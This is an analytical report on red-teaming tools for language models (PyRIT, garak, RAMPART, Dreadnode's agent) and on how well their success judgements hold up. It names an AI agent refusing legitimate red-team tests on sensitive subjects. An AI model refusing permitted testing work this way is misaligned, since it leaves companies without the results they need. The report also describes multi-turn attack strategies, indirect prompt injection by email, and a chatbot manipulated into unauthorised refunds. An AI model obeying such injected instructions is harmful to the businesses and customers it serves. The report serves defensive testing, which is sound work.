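A garak scan takes one command because its attacks are already written. PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, helps testers carry out attacks they design for a particular system. Microsoft released it on 22 February 2024 (Microsoft, 2024). The tool flags areas that need further investigation, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Releases Red Teaming Tool for Generative AI*, so an expert still has to follow up on its findings.

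### Why Microsoft automated only part of the work

PyRIT came from the Microsoft AI Red Team, which the company set up in 2018 to look for ordinary security flaws and run evasion attacks on classifiers. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) explain that fully manual testing became impractical because Microsoft was building many more AI products and each one could be attacked in more ways. Newer models accept images and speech and can operate other software.

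Bullwinkel and colleagues want software to do the repetitive work, such as rewriting a prompt many ways, sending each version repeatedly and sorting the replies. People should decide which harms to look for, plan attacks that involve several parts of a system, and judge the difficult replies. For the customer-service chatbot, the engineer would decide to test for unauthorised refunds, and PyRIT could then try 500 ways of asking for one.

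Judging harm is hard to automate. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, a language model is good at spotting hate speech or explicit sexual content but less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity or weapons of mass destruction, where the team has had to call in specialists. The right answer can also depend on who is asking. The team held long conversations with a chatbot while playing users in distress, such as someone who had lost a loved one. It is working with experts in psychology and medicine on guidelines for what counts as a risky reply.

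### The six components and how they have changed

Munoz and Minnich (2024) describe the original design in their paper on PyRIT. It has six kinds of component:

- A target is anything that receives prompts, such as a bare model or the company's chatbot.
- A dataset holds the starting prompts, including templates with gaps for the tester's own goal.
- A converter changes a prompt before PyRIT sends it, for example by translating it, encoding it or turning it into speech.
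- A scorer, PyRIT's name for an evaluator, answers a question about each reply, such as whether the chatbot refused. The answer can be yes or no, a category or a point on a scale.
- Memory is a database of every prompt, reply and score.
- An orchestrator carries out the attack strategy. It connects the other five and determines what to send next.

Testers can swap any of these without rewriting the rest, and can apply several converters in a row. According to an early version of Microsoft's documentation, converters and scorers can also use targets. The same kind of connection that reaches the chatbot can therefore reach a model that translates prompts or scores replies.

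By August 2025, Microsoft had replaced PyRIT's orchestrators with components called attacks, one for each strategy. They do much the same job, but scripts written for the 2024 version probably need changes. Microsoft's current project page also describes two additions. Scenarios are standard sets of attacks that a team can run against hundreds of objectives, covering harms such as data leakage. CoPyRIT is a web interface for people who prefer to write the attacks themselves and let the tool keep the records.

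Scenarios make PyRIT more like a scanner, just as context-aware scanning makes garak more like a framework. *PyRIT Assess*, a profile of the tool by the consultancy Rubinlake, reports that version 1.0.0, released on 24 July 2026, includes attack techniques taken from garak. It also reports about 80,000 downloads in the 30 days to 30 September 2026, so PyRIT, unlike Counterfit, has not been abandoned.

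### A multi-turn test

A chatbot may refuse a blunt request but give in after several messages. To test for this, PyRIT can use a second language model as the attacker. The engineer writes an objective (get the chatbot to promise a refund on an order more than 30 days old), a question for the scorer and a limit of, say, five turns. The test then runs as a loop:

1. The attacking model receives the objective and writes a message, which PyRIT sends to the chatbot.
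2. The chatbot replies, and PyRIT stores the exchange in memory.
3. The scorer, often a third model, answers the engineer's question: does this reply promise a refund that the policy doesn't allow?
4. If the answer is yes, the test ends and counts as a success for the attacker. If it is no, the attacking model receives the reply and writes another message, until it reaches the limit.

In an invented example, the attacking model first sends a question about the refund rules, and the chatbot replies with the 30-day limit. The second message says the parcel arrived late, but the chatbot still refuses. The third claims that a colleague already approved an exception, and the chatbot promises the refund. The scorer returns yes, and the test ends with two turns left.

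PyRIT can adapt its attack to the target model's replies, which a fixed list of prompts can't do. Garak's atkgen also adapts, but it tests only for toxic language, while PyRIT users can set any objective and choose from several strategies. Crescendo, for example, starts with harmless questions and escalates gradually. Tree of Attacks with Pruning has the attacking model write several candidate messages, drops the weak ones and develops the rest.

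Talk Python's *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT* describes two points in the loop where the tester can step in, to edit the attack prompt and to decide the final score. Deciding the score is useful because a wrong "yes" from the scorer ends the conversation before the attack has worked, and a wrong "no" can lead the attacking model to abandon a message that did work.

The loop also uses many model calls. If the scorer is a language model, every turn takes at least three calls. Testing 100 objectives with ten conversations each and five turns per conversation could take 15,000 calls.

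Finding a good attacking model is also a problem because many commercial models refuse to write attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues say PyRIT can use uncensored versions of powerful models like GPT-4, which few people outside the big AI companies can get. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, warns in *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) that other users must keep working around these refusals and spend time finding models that are good at both attacking and scoring. A customer may therefore get worse results from PyRIT than Microsoft does.

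### The Gandalf experiment

Munoz and Minnich demonstrate the loop on Gandalf, an online game from the security company Lakera. The player tries to talk a chatbot into revealing a secret password, and the defences get stronger at each level. PyRIT passed the first four of ten levels.

The Gandalf example shows that one model can attack another without a person writing each message, but it provides very little evidence about deployed products. Success in the game means finding the right password, so it doesn't require judging whether a response is harmful. Gandalf also can't leak customer records or issue refunds, as some deployed products can. An expert could pass the four easiest levels by hand, so they are a poor test of Microsoft's argument that automation extends what experts can do.

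### Microsoft's record of its own use

Evidence from real operations should be better, but nearly all of it comes from Microsoft itself. The PyRIT paper reports that Microsoft's AI Red Team had used the tool in more than 100 operations, including tests of Copilot assistants and the Phi-3 language models. It also includes a case study from a real operation, chosen by the team that built the tool.

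The figure of 100 operations is doubtful. Bullwinkel and colleagues count "over 80 operations covering more than 100 products" between 2021 and October 2024, the month Munoz and Minnich presented their paper. That count covers all the team's operations on generative AI, whether or not they used PyRIT. Somebody may have confused operations with products. Either figure would mean Microsoft used PyRIT seriously, but the number of operations doesn't show how much the tool contributed to each one.

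In their lesson on automation, Bullwinkel and colleagues say that PyRIT moved the team from fully manual probing to red teaming with automated support. They credit it with finding serious vulnerabilities faster and covering more of the possible risks. It can also send the same attack many times, which would be tedious by hand, so the team can estimate how often a failure occurs. But they don't say how many flaws PyRIT found that manual testers had missed, the figure that would test their argument.

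None of their five case studies mentions PyRIT, and some relied heavily on people. To test an image generator for gender bias, the team sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. In another operation, testers wrote a series of prompt injections that revealed an application's internal functions, got the application to write a script that ran those functions, and extracted private user data. These examples are better evidence for keeping experts involved than for automating their work.

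### What PyRIT can't observe

The Cloud Security Alliance's outside evaluation, a joint project with the OWASP AI Exchange, rates PyRIT highly for multi-turn attacks and record-keeping, and finds it easy to run from other software. It also says that PyRIT is hard for beginners to learn and relies on an expert to plan the tests and interpret the results.

Its most important criticism is about agents, AI systems that can take actions with other software. PyRIT tests what a model writes, not what it does. If the company's chatbot can issue refunds by itself, it might say it sent the money when it hasn't, or refuse a refund but send it anyway. A scorer that reads only the reply would get both cases wrong. The engineer could connect PyRIT to the refund system's records, but this takes extra work.

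The evaluation came out in June 2026 but describes the older version of PyRIT, which used orchestrators. Its criticisms of the difficult setup and lack of ready-made tests may therefore be partly out of date.

### Moving the tests to developers

Microsoft has since tried to bring PyRIT's attacks to people who aren't red teamers. Its AI Red Teaming Agent is a hosted service in Foundry, the company's platform for building AI applications, so developers don't have to assemble the components themselves. Microsoft (2025) announced a public preview of new features in November 2025, with more than 20 attack strategies. The tests for agents check for leaks of sensitive data, prohibited actions and prompt injection.

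RAMPART, released on 20 May 2026, gives developers more control. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) says that PyRIT helps security researchers find flaws in a finished system, while RAMPART is for engineers still building one. RAMPART uses PyRIT's attacks but runs inside pytest, a program many Python developers already use to test their code.

For the refund chatbot, the main danger might be an email with hidden instructions to send money to an attacker. The engineer would write a short adapter that connects the chatbot to RAMPART, then a test that plants such an email and asks the chatbot to summarize the inbox. The test fails if the chatbot calls the refund tool. RAMPART can check which tools an agent used and what happened as a result, so it covers actions that PyRIT alone would miss. RAMPART's most mature tests are for this kind of indirect prompt injection.

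Like a Promptfoo test, a PyRIT test can run every time a chatbot's code changes and block the change if the test fails. If a red team finds a new flaw, an engineer can turn it into a test so that the flaw doesn't return unnoticed in a later version. Microsoft wants engineers to write and run these tests themselves and treat failures like any other bug.

Because a model's behaviour varies, RAMPART can repeat a test and require a minimum share of safe runs. Microsoft gives 80% as an example. With only ten runs, this would be a weak check, because an agent that behaves safely 70% of the time would have a 38% chance of getting the eight or more safe runs needed to pass. With 100 runs, that chance falls to about 2%.

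A low threshold is also risky in itself. If an agent is safe in 80% of runs, an attacker who sends five malicious emails has a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% chance that at least one works, assuming the attempts are independent. An 80% threshold might be acceptable for rude replies, but it makes little sense for payments.

Microsoft has used RAMPART to investigate reported flaws in its own products. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded Microsoft's AI Red Team, told CyberScoop that this condensed a week of manual work into hours (*Meet Rampart and Clarity, Microsoft’s new red team combo AI agents*). The work included reproducing a flaw, finding variants of it, fixing them and testing again. The claim is plausible because much of this work is repetitive, but it comes from the tool's owner on launch day.

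Some problems take less work to prevent than to test for. Alongside RAMPART, Microsoft released Clarity, a program that asks a team questions about its plans before anyone writes code. Microsoft says its most expensive safety failures almost always come from design mistakes, such as giving an agent a tool without working through what could go wrong. A company that doesn't let its chatbot issue refunds needs far fewer tests of whether an attacker can trigger one.

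### Dreadnode's case for an agent as operator

Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda helped create PyRIT and Counterfit, but now thinks that such tools leave people with too much of the wrong work. He and his colleagues at Dreadnode agree that people should set the goals and judge what the findings mean, but disagree about who should choose and combine the attacks.

Dheekonda and colleagues argue that a library gets harder to use as it improves. Dreadnode's collection has 45 attacks and 450 transformations, which make 20,250 possible pairs before anyone chooses a scorer. Few testers could know which pairs suit a particular target. If their first choice fails, they have to change the code and start again.

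Dreadnode's agent makes these choices for the operator and writes a Python script for each test. The operator can then ask the agent to try a gradual approach, or to translate the prompts, without describing the target again. A specialist can inspect the scripts or run them again. According to Dreadnode's *Traditional-ML red teaming suite* (2026), the company added more attacks on ordinary classifiers in July 2026, including extraction and membership inference. The underlying software kit is open source, but operators need access to Dreadnode's platform to use the agent.

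Dheekonda and colleagues also cite an earlier study by a team that included Pearce and Landers. It covered 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. This result supports automation in general, including PyRIT, but people who automate their attacks may also be more skilled, which could explain part of the gap. The study also doesn't show that an agent chooses attacks better than an expert would.

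### The Llama Scout study

To demonstrate the agent, Dheekonda and colleagues used it to test Llama Scout, an open model from Meta, on 68 goals involving harmful content or bias. The agent used three multi-turn or search-based attacks, with four ways of transforming the prompts and one setting that left them unchanged. It ran 674 attacks, totaling 7,727 attempts, in about three hours. Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, both wrote the attacks and scored the replies.

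The platform gave each attack a score from 0 to 1 for how fully Llama Scout had complied:

| Score | Severity | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | Critical | 232 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | High | 141 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | Medium | 48 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Low | 152 |
| Under 0.3 | Not counted as a finding | 101 |

The reported success rate of about 85% matches the first four rows, 573 attacks out of 674. But the same results list only 401 full jailbreaks and 20 partial ones, along with 253 refusals. The full and partial jailbreaks total 421, the same as the first three rows, so the 152 low-severity findings in the fourth row were apparently refusals that the platform counted as successes. Counting them as refusals lowers the success rate to 62%, which is still a poor result for Llama Scout but much less striking than 85%.

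The breakdown by attack is hard to reconcile with either figure. Dheekonda and colleagues report success rates of 100% for two of the attacks and 96% for the third, and no average of these can be as low as 85%. The rates for individual attacks may count a goal as achieved if any of several attempts worked.

Llama Scout was also too easy a target to test the agent's judgement. If two of the three attacks always worked, it hardly mattered which one the agent picked. Even untransformed prompts had a reported success rate of 80%. PyRIT already offers Crescendo and Tree of Attacks with Pruning, two of the attacks the agent used, so an expert with PyRIT might have got similar results. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the agent's choices with an expert's. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much time the agent saved on this test either.

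Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* points out that Llama Scout is a mid-size model from April 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest current systems. The three hours covered only part of Dreadnode's collection of attacks, and a full assessment takes days. Dheekonda told the site that skilled people are still better at unfamiliar kinds of attack and at persuasion that depends heavily on context. He also confirmed that he had not coordinated with Meta before publishing harmful output from its model.

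The agent can also refuse to run a legitimate test. Dheekonda said that the model operating it sometimes mistakes such tests for harmful requests, especially on sensitive subjects such as self-harm. Help Net Security reports that this is why the study used Kimi. PyRIT users have a similar problem with their attacking models, but a person who writes the script can choose the attack without relying on the model. If an agent declined to test the most dangerous subjects, a company would lack results where it most needs them, and the operator would have to notice the gaps.

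Dreadnode has a commercial interest in making the older tools look slow, though the Cloud Security Alliance also found PyRIT hard to learn. Even with faster attacks, experts still have to check the findings. At five minutes each, a specialist would need about 48 hours to check all 573, or 16 times as long as the test itself.

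## Whether security teams use the tools routinely

When people say that companies have adopted an attack tool, they could mean any of four things. Each needs different evidence:

| Kind of adoption | Evidence for it | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | GitHub stars, downloads | Anyone who has run the tool |
| Trial | An account of a run on a real model | A second run |
| Use by a specialist team | A red team that names the tool and the systems it attacked | Tests of the company's other products |
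| Routine use | Dated results from several releases, a named owner, and records of fixes or decisions | Proof that the tests are any good |

Use of a scanner such as garak becomes routine when somebody has to run it before each release and can delay the release if the results are bad. An engineer at a company with a refund chatbot might star garak on GitHub and run one scan a month later. If the scan finds a few failures and nobody runs it again, the company has only tried garak. A larger company's red team might use garak on its riskiest product before launch but never test its other 40 products.

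Public data can also miss routine use. A bank that keeps its own copy of a tool and runs it every night adds almost nothing to the download count, and it has little reason to publish the results.

### What 28 organisations told Microsoft in 2020

For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations. All 28 said the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but only five had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Only six, all large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst said "Our top threat vector is spearphishing and malware on the box", meaning deceptive emails aimed at particular employees and malicious software on their computers.

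Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they did not secure their machine-learning systems. Three more organisations, all government bodies, did not answer satisfactorily. The paper's introduction reports that 25 of 28 organisations lacked the right tools, but its findings give 22 of 25. Perhaps somebody counted the three missing answers as a lack of tools. The percentages are close (89% and 88%), but the figure in the introduction, which Microsoft quoted when it launched Counterfit, suggests that every organisation answered.

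A bigger problem is that the paper uses the same 22 organisations to answer two questions, whether they had the right tools and whether they secured their models at all. The answers can differ, because a company might protect a model by limiting who can query it, without ever running an attack.

The sample probably makes industry look better prepared than it was. Ten of the 28 organisations were in cybersecurity, another 12 were in sensitive fields such as healthcare and banking, and none were start-ups. If these organisations weren't securing their models, a typical company in 2020 probably wasn't either.

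The interviews also suggest why the early libraries had little appeal outside research. When Siva Kumar and colleagues asked organisations which attack would hurt them most, ten chose poisoning, six chose model theft and only two chose evasion, the main subject of CleverHans and Foolbox. Many security analysts also assumed that Google and Facebook had already tested TensorFlow and PyTorch against attacks, and that models built with them were therefore safe. Ten organisations rented machine learning as a service, and one respondent expected the provider to make it robust.

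Siva Kumar and colleagues wanted companies to make attack testing part of ordinary software development. They named CleverHans, secml and ART as tools that could already test a running model to some degree. They hoped developers would add such tools to the release pipeline, the series of automatic steps that checks new code before it reaches customers. Engineers would then see failed attack tests alongside other failed tests, without having to learn a separate process.

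Siva Kumar and colleagues modelled their proposal on a change in how Microsoft developed its own software. After the Code Red worm exploited a one-line mistake in a Microsoft web server in 2001, the company stopped new development for two months to fix known flaws, then made security checks a standard part of writing software. They say that Windows Vista had 45% fewer reported vulnerabilities than Windows XP, although the two systems differed in many other ways. They count 122 organisations that follow some form of this process. For machine learning, the equivalent was still a proposal in 2020. They described AI red teaming as unexplored outside Facebook, even though Microsoft now dates its own AI red team to 2018.

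### What data scientists knew and did

A year later, *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) reported on 15 interviews with practitioners. Thirteen practitioners mentioned ordinary security measures such as passwords and encryption. Only eight of them also mentioned a defence against attacks on models, and they had often built it into the system without thinking of it as security. People could therefore answer "no" to a survey question about whether their company tests for "adversarial machine learning" even if they do something similar under another name.

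Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. While 82% said they knew about machine learning, only 28.7% said they knew about attacks on it. The second figure may be too high for the industry as a whole, because the researchers approached people through several online communities, including the Slack group for ART. Nine people they contacted declined after seeing the questionnaire, some because they felt they didn't know enough.

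Many respondents had no pressing reason to run attack tests. Half thought an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months was unlikely or very unlikely. Twenty-four knew of someone getting around one of their AI systems, but only five described anything that Grosse and colleagues could classify as an attack on machine learning. Two of these were image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, which the respondents doubted were deliberate. Two in five respondents worked for organisations that were still starting to develop models or moving them into production, and these organisations often had no regular release to test.

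Organisations had more protective measures if they had run models for longer, had already experienced an incident or expected an attack. Their size made no significant difference. But the examples of measures that Grosse and colleagues give are documentation, fail-safe plans and incident response, and a company can have all three without attacking its own model. One respondent mentioned seeing poisoning and evasion during a penetration test, which is more direct evidence of testing but doesn't show that anyone repeated the test.

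The clearest evidence of non-use comes from *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023), based on interviews with 21 data scientists and engineers. Only one had tested a model against attacks before release, and none knew of any tool for this, although secml and several others were freely available. Mink and colleagues recruited participants on Upwork, a website for freelancers, with an advertisement that did not mention security. People interested in security were therefore no more likely than others to apply, which makes this sample better than Grosse and colleagues' for measuring awareness.

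The sample of 21 people is small, and even if it had been random, the result would be compatible with up to about 13% of practitioners knowing of a tool. Freelancers may also differ from permanent staff.

Most participants tested their models, but for accuracy and ordinary mistakes rather than attacks. One told his colleagues to enter anything they liked and promised a treat to whoever broke the model. This resembles red teaming, but people typing odd inputs are unlikely to find the small, calculated changes that PGD or HopSkipJump would.

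Mink and colleagues found several reasons for the lack of attack testing:

- Usually nobody was responsible for it. Participants thought it was the security team's job, or the web developers', or the company owner's.
- Data scientists and security staff rarely worked together. A banking data scientist said the two groups lived in different worlds.
- Projects had tight deadlines, and defences cost money and could make the model less accurate.
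- Some participants misunderstood the threat. One company offered its models to customers through an online interface, but an engineer there believed an attacker would first have to break into the company's internal systems to fool them.

A person who holds the last belief has no reason to try Counterfit's black-box attacks.

Mink and colleagues interviewed people who build models, so their study could have missed tests that security teams ran without telling the developers. Some participants knew of penetration tests on the surrounding computer systems. But a thorough test of a model with the older tools would be hard to hide from its developers, because somebody has to connect the model, supply sample inputs and explain what the input features mean. The only participant who could consult specialists in machine-learning security was a defence contractor, which is consistent with only a few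 unusual organisations doing this work.

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 12 professionals, some of whom were recruited at a conference in 2023, so some of its evidence may be older than the publication date suggests. Five had encountered security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects. People with work experience in security were significantly more concerned about attacks on models (p = 0.035), while experience in machine learning had no significant effect (p = 0.056). With only 12 people, the difference between those p-values means very little. The survey gives some idea of what worries professionals, but it can't show how many of them run attack tools.

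### Red teamers who don't rely on automated tools

Most of these studies focused on people who build models, but Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who red-team generative AI or work closely with those who do, for *Organization Matters*. Of the 15 people in the main study, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on them, although one would expect this group to use the tools routinely if anyone did.

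They complained that the tools were inaccurate, performed poorly or didn't fit their needs. One, who worked on a social media platform, said people still had to review some content because a program couldn't judge it. Another wanted tools that adapt to each field, and thought experts from many fields would have to supply the first examples. These complaints resemble Microsoft's reasons for keeping people involved in its tests.

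The interviews concern automated tools in general, so they don't support conclusions about garak or PyRIT in particular. Five participants were university researchers, and more than half of all participants had less than a year of red-teaming experience. Chinese companies also work under different rules from American or European ones. One participant tested a government chatbot against an official list of four to five thousand sensitive terms. A general-purpose jailbreak scanner would be of limited use for that task.

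Some of the teams had automated part of their work without a packaged tool. One red teamer needed large amounts of convincing misinformation to attack a model, so he had ChatGPT rewrite each piece in many ways. His whole team then adopted the method. A checklist survey of garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo use would miss this team.

Ren and colleagues also show that regular testing can fall short of routine use because the results don't always lead to fixes. Eleven participants said red teaming began only after developers had built the software, and some teams started just before release. By then, acting on a serious finding is expensive and causes delay. One team attacked a weather-prediction system and paused the sensors connected to it. Managers ordered the team to stop, and the defenders had no way to fix the flaw. At another company, the boss hinted that the attackers should let the defenders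 win.

These stories are a reason to be careful with any survey in which companies report on themselves, because both teams could have truthfully answered that they red-teamed their product before release.

### Recommendations and product support

Several respected organisations now recommend attack tools or make them available. Red Hat, which sells software to large companies, has done both with garak. Aracan's tutorial of 29 September 2026 takes readers through a first scan. It is for people who want to test a model immediately with "hardware I already own".

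Red Hat's product documentation, which includes instructions for garak's newer scans, could have a larger effect on routine use. A company that already manages its models with Red Hat's software could schedule scans where it deploys them, without having to find, approve and install a separate scanner. The documentation shows that customers can run scans, but not how many do. Red Hat would have to report that number, and to show routine use it would also have to report how many customers are still running scans several releases later.

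Support from public bodies and industry groups does not show that security teams use a tool routinely. NIST publishes Dioptra, a free platform for testing how attacks affect a model, and the Cloud Security Alliance and the OWASP AI Exchange gave PyRIT a partly favourable review. A security manager might choose a tool because of such support, particularly if an auditor is likely to ask about it, but the auditor would ask for scan results to check whether the company used it.

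Government funding did lead to the use of ART, but in defence research and evaluation projects with specialist staff. These projects belong in the third row of the table above.

According to SANS Institute's *SEC536*, the page for a course on penetration testing of AI systems, a 2026 survey of 536 cybersecurity and IT practitioners found that 61% used AI in red-team work, compared with a minority the year before. That figure doesn't measure how many teams test AI systems, because it could include red teams that only use AI to help with an attack, such as by asking a chatbot to write a fake email for a test of a company's employees. The course itself is better evidence, since SANS presumably expects enough people to pay for it, but it shows interest in testing AI systems rather than routine use of the tools.

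### Stars, downloads and releases

The tools for language models attract far more attention than the older ones did. Agent Security Index took these figures from GitHub on 9 November 2026:

| Tool | GitHub stars | Latest release | Latest code change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | 26,998 | 25 October 2026 | 9 November 2026 |
| garak | 9,967 | 16 October 2026 | 6 November 2026 |
| Giskard | 5,947 | 25 October 2026 | 9 November 2026 |
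| PyRIT | 4,777 | 4 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 |

Garak has more than ten times as many stars as Counterfit, which had 942 in the OECD's catalogue. Promptfoo's total is harder to interpret because some of the people who starred it may never have run an attack. Developers also use it for ordinary quality tests, such as checking that a chatbot gives the right opening hours.

Dheekonda and colleagues name PyRIT, garak, Promptfoo and Meta's CyberSecEval (a set of security tests for language models) as the most widely adopted frameworks for automated AI red teaming. The star counts make this believable for the first three, but even the most popular tools can have few regular users.

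Downloads are only a slightly better measure of use than stars. PyRIT had about 80,000 downloads in the 30 days to the end of September 2026, almost three times ART's figure for a similar period in June. A company that routinely runs 50 tests a day, and whose release pipeline installs a fresh copy of PyRIT for each one, would download it 1,500 times a month, so 53 such companies could account for the whole total. The same total could come from 80,000 people who each installed PyRIT once and gave up, in which case it would have no regular users.

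The dates in the table matter because regular updates are close to a precondition for routine use. A company is unlikely to let its releases depend on a tool that nobody maintains. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red-teaming tools, unlike the mature tools of conventional red teams, are mostly research code, often neglected and not designed for testing at the scale of real products. This description fits CleverHans and Counterfit, whose development had stopped by then, but it is too harsh on garak and PyRIT, which had the backing of large companies and were updated regularly in 2025.

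The same paper recommends that red teams share the tools they build and connect them to existing security tools. Microsoft and MITRE had already tried such a connection with Counterfit's CALDERA plug-in, and development of Counterfit stopped in the same year. Integration with existing tools may help, but it is not enough to keep a tool in development.

Business deals suggest that some large companies expect demand to grow. According to Agent Security Index, the security company CrowdStrike agreed on 3 November 2026 to buy Dreadnode, a year after Zscaler, another security company, announced that it was buying SPLX, which red-teams AI assistants. The software company Anaconda announced in August 2026 that it was buying Enkrypt AI, which also offers red teaming. OpenAI already owns Promptfoo. The buyers may have seen private sales figures that support their optimism, or they may be buying early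 into a market that is still very small.

### Did use spread, or stay with specialists?

One reading of the evidence is that specialist teams used the tools but few others did. Microsoft's red team used Counterfit and later, as Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, PyRIT, while DARPA's researchers used ART. These groups had people who understood both security and machine learning, and their job was to find flaws. Outside such groups, the people interviewed and surveyed knew little about the attacks and made almost no use of the tools.

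This reading fits the older tools well. ART and Counterfit were hard for an ordinary security team to use, and a team that could use them might be testing for evasion when its company was more concerned about poisoning or stolen data.

The other reading is that use spread once language models became common, because testers needed only to send and receive text. Garak can scan a hosted model with one command. Every chatbot accepts text, so a prompt written for one can be sent to another unchanged. Many more companies also have AI systems to test, including some that have never trained a model.

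The timing of the surveys leaves this possibility open. Siva Kumar and colleagues published in 2020, Grosse and colleagues in 2022, and Mink and colleagues in August 2023, two months after garak first appeared. PyRIT came out in February 2024. These studies are good evidence that the tools for classifiers failed to reach most practitioners, but they can't show whether practitioners adopted tools that were new or not yet released.

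Ren and colleagues' interviews are the main evidence from the later period, and they count against widespread use. The obstacles that Mink and colleagues found, which were largely organisational, also count against it. A one-command scanner makes a test much easier to run, but someone still has to be assigned to read the results and given the time to fix the problems and the authority to delay a launch. However, managers can understand a chatbot's failures more easily than a fraud model's. Anyone can see what is wrong with a screenshot of a chatbot promising a refund that the company doesn't owe, and this might make it easier to find someone to take responsibility for the tests.

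Interest in the tools and trials of them have probably spread well beyond specialist teams since 2023. The downloads, product support and beginners' tutorials would be hard to explain otherwise. Routine use could be growing too, especially among developers who run Promptfoo with their other automated tests, but there is little public evidence of this, and most of it comes from companies describing their own products.

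### Data that would settle the question

A good survey would take a random sample of companies that have released a product built on a language model and record whether each has its own AI red team. It would also ask for details that are hard to exaggerate: the name of the tool, the dates of the last three runs, the person responsible, and what the company changed after the last failure. Companies use "red-teaming" to describe anything from a yearly exercise to an afternoon of informal testing, so asking only whether they do it would not be enough.

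With answers from 400 companies, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. If 30% of the companies without a red team could give test dates that matched their last three releases, the second reading would be right, and use would have spread. If only 2% could, compared with 60% of the companies with a red team, the tools would still be used mainly by specialists. The researchers should also ask to see a sample of the test records, because a manager who answers the survey may not know that the tests stopped six months ago.

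The owners of the tools may already have some data on routine use. Promptfoo's free edition covers up to 10,000 probes a month, according to Agent Security Index, so its owner, OpenAI, presumably has some way of counting them. The share of new users still running attacks after three months would be far more informative than a total number of users, if OpenAI published it. Regular monthly use would suggest scheduled tests, whereas a team that stopped after a single burst was probably just trying the tool.

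Researchers could study routine use on a smaller scale without anyone's permission. Many software projects publish their code and the files that control their automatic tests. A researcher could search those files for commands that run garak, Promptfoo or RAMPART, then check how often the tests ran over the following year and whether a failed test ever blocked a change. The method would cover only projects with public code, so it would miss most banks and hospitals.

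## Whether a tool's verdict can be trusted

A company can run a scanner before every release and still make bad decisions if the scanner miscounts successful attacks. The attack success rate depends on the evaluator's verdicts, so switching evaluators can change the rate even when the attacks and the chatbot's replies stay the same.

With image classifiers, most bad measurements came from weak attacks. With chatbots, the evaluator can be at fault too.

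### Why success is hard to judge

An evaluator that looks for polite refusals can misjudge whether an attack worked. Suppose a customer asks a chatbot for a refund after 60 days and it replies, "I'm sorry, but I can't approve refunds after 30 days. I've made an exception for you this time." The evaluator would count this as a refusal, although the chatbot approved the refund. It would also wrongly count the attack as successful if the reply began "Absolutely, let's get this sorted!" but then only gave the address of the returns department.

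Many replies fall between refusal and compliance. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people rated replies from 1 (an outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or more as harmful. A 3 means the reply gave some relevant information but with major caveats or gaps. Drawing the line at 4 would have lowered the success rates for the same replies. The researchers also counted a reply as harmful even if its instructions wouldn't have worked, because they were measuring whether the model complied. A company that cares about actual damage might count such replies differently.

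*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the evaluator from the success criterion it is supposed to apply. For the refund chatbot, the criterion might be whether a customer could reasonably hold the company to the reply.

### String matching, classifiers and language-model judges

String matching searches a reply for fixed words or patterns. It takes almost no compute and gives the same answer every time, and anyone can see the reason for a verdict. In the version of garak tested in *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026), 82% of the built-in evaluators used rules of this kind.

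String matching can misjudge a reply because it ignores context. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) describes a Giskard evaluator that treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal. When a jailbroken model stated that it was willing to produce unethical content, Giskard recorded the reply as safe. In another case, a garak evaluator looked for the name of a role-play character followed by a colon. The model took on the role but left out the colon, so garak recorded a failed attack.

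A classifier learns from labelled examples to separate harmful replies from harmless ones. It can detect a threat that contains no telltale word, but it covers only the kinds of harm in its training data, which probably don't include breaking one company's refund policy. *MultiBreak* (2026) compares Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, with a GPT model acting as judge. Llama Guard wrongly flagged many more harmless replies, but its verdicts matched people's more often overall, presumably because the GPT judge missed more of the harmful replies. Llama Guard might therefore suit a team that reads every flagged reply better than one that blocks a release after a single flag.

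A language-model judge receives a question in plain English, so it can apply the refund policy directly. PyRIT and Giskard also prompt the judge to explain its verdict, which helps a person spot mistakes. In one PyRIT test, the target model gave two answers, a refusal followed by advice on hiding one's tracks online. The judge mentioned the advice in its explanation but concluded that the attack had failed, because it treated any refusal as decisive.

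Judges also raise false alarms. Giskard uses a language model to write requirements for each test, and in one case the model required the chatbot to tell users how to report problems. The chatbot refused to explain how to hack a school's computers, but Giskard marked the reply as a vulnerability because it left that out. Tone can mislead judges too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites an earlier finding that starting a reply with an apology could shift judges' preferences by up to 98%.

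### The 2024 comparison of four scanners

Brokman and colleagues at Fujitsu tested garak, Giskard, PyRIT and CyberSecEval in the second half of 2024. They sent about 5,000 prompts to four language models and had each tool score the replies. They then labelled 1,045 attacks and replies by hand to estimate how inaccurate each tool's success rate might be.

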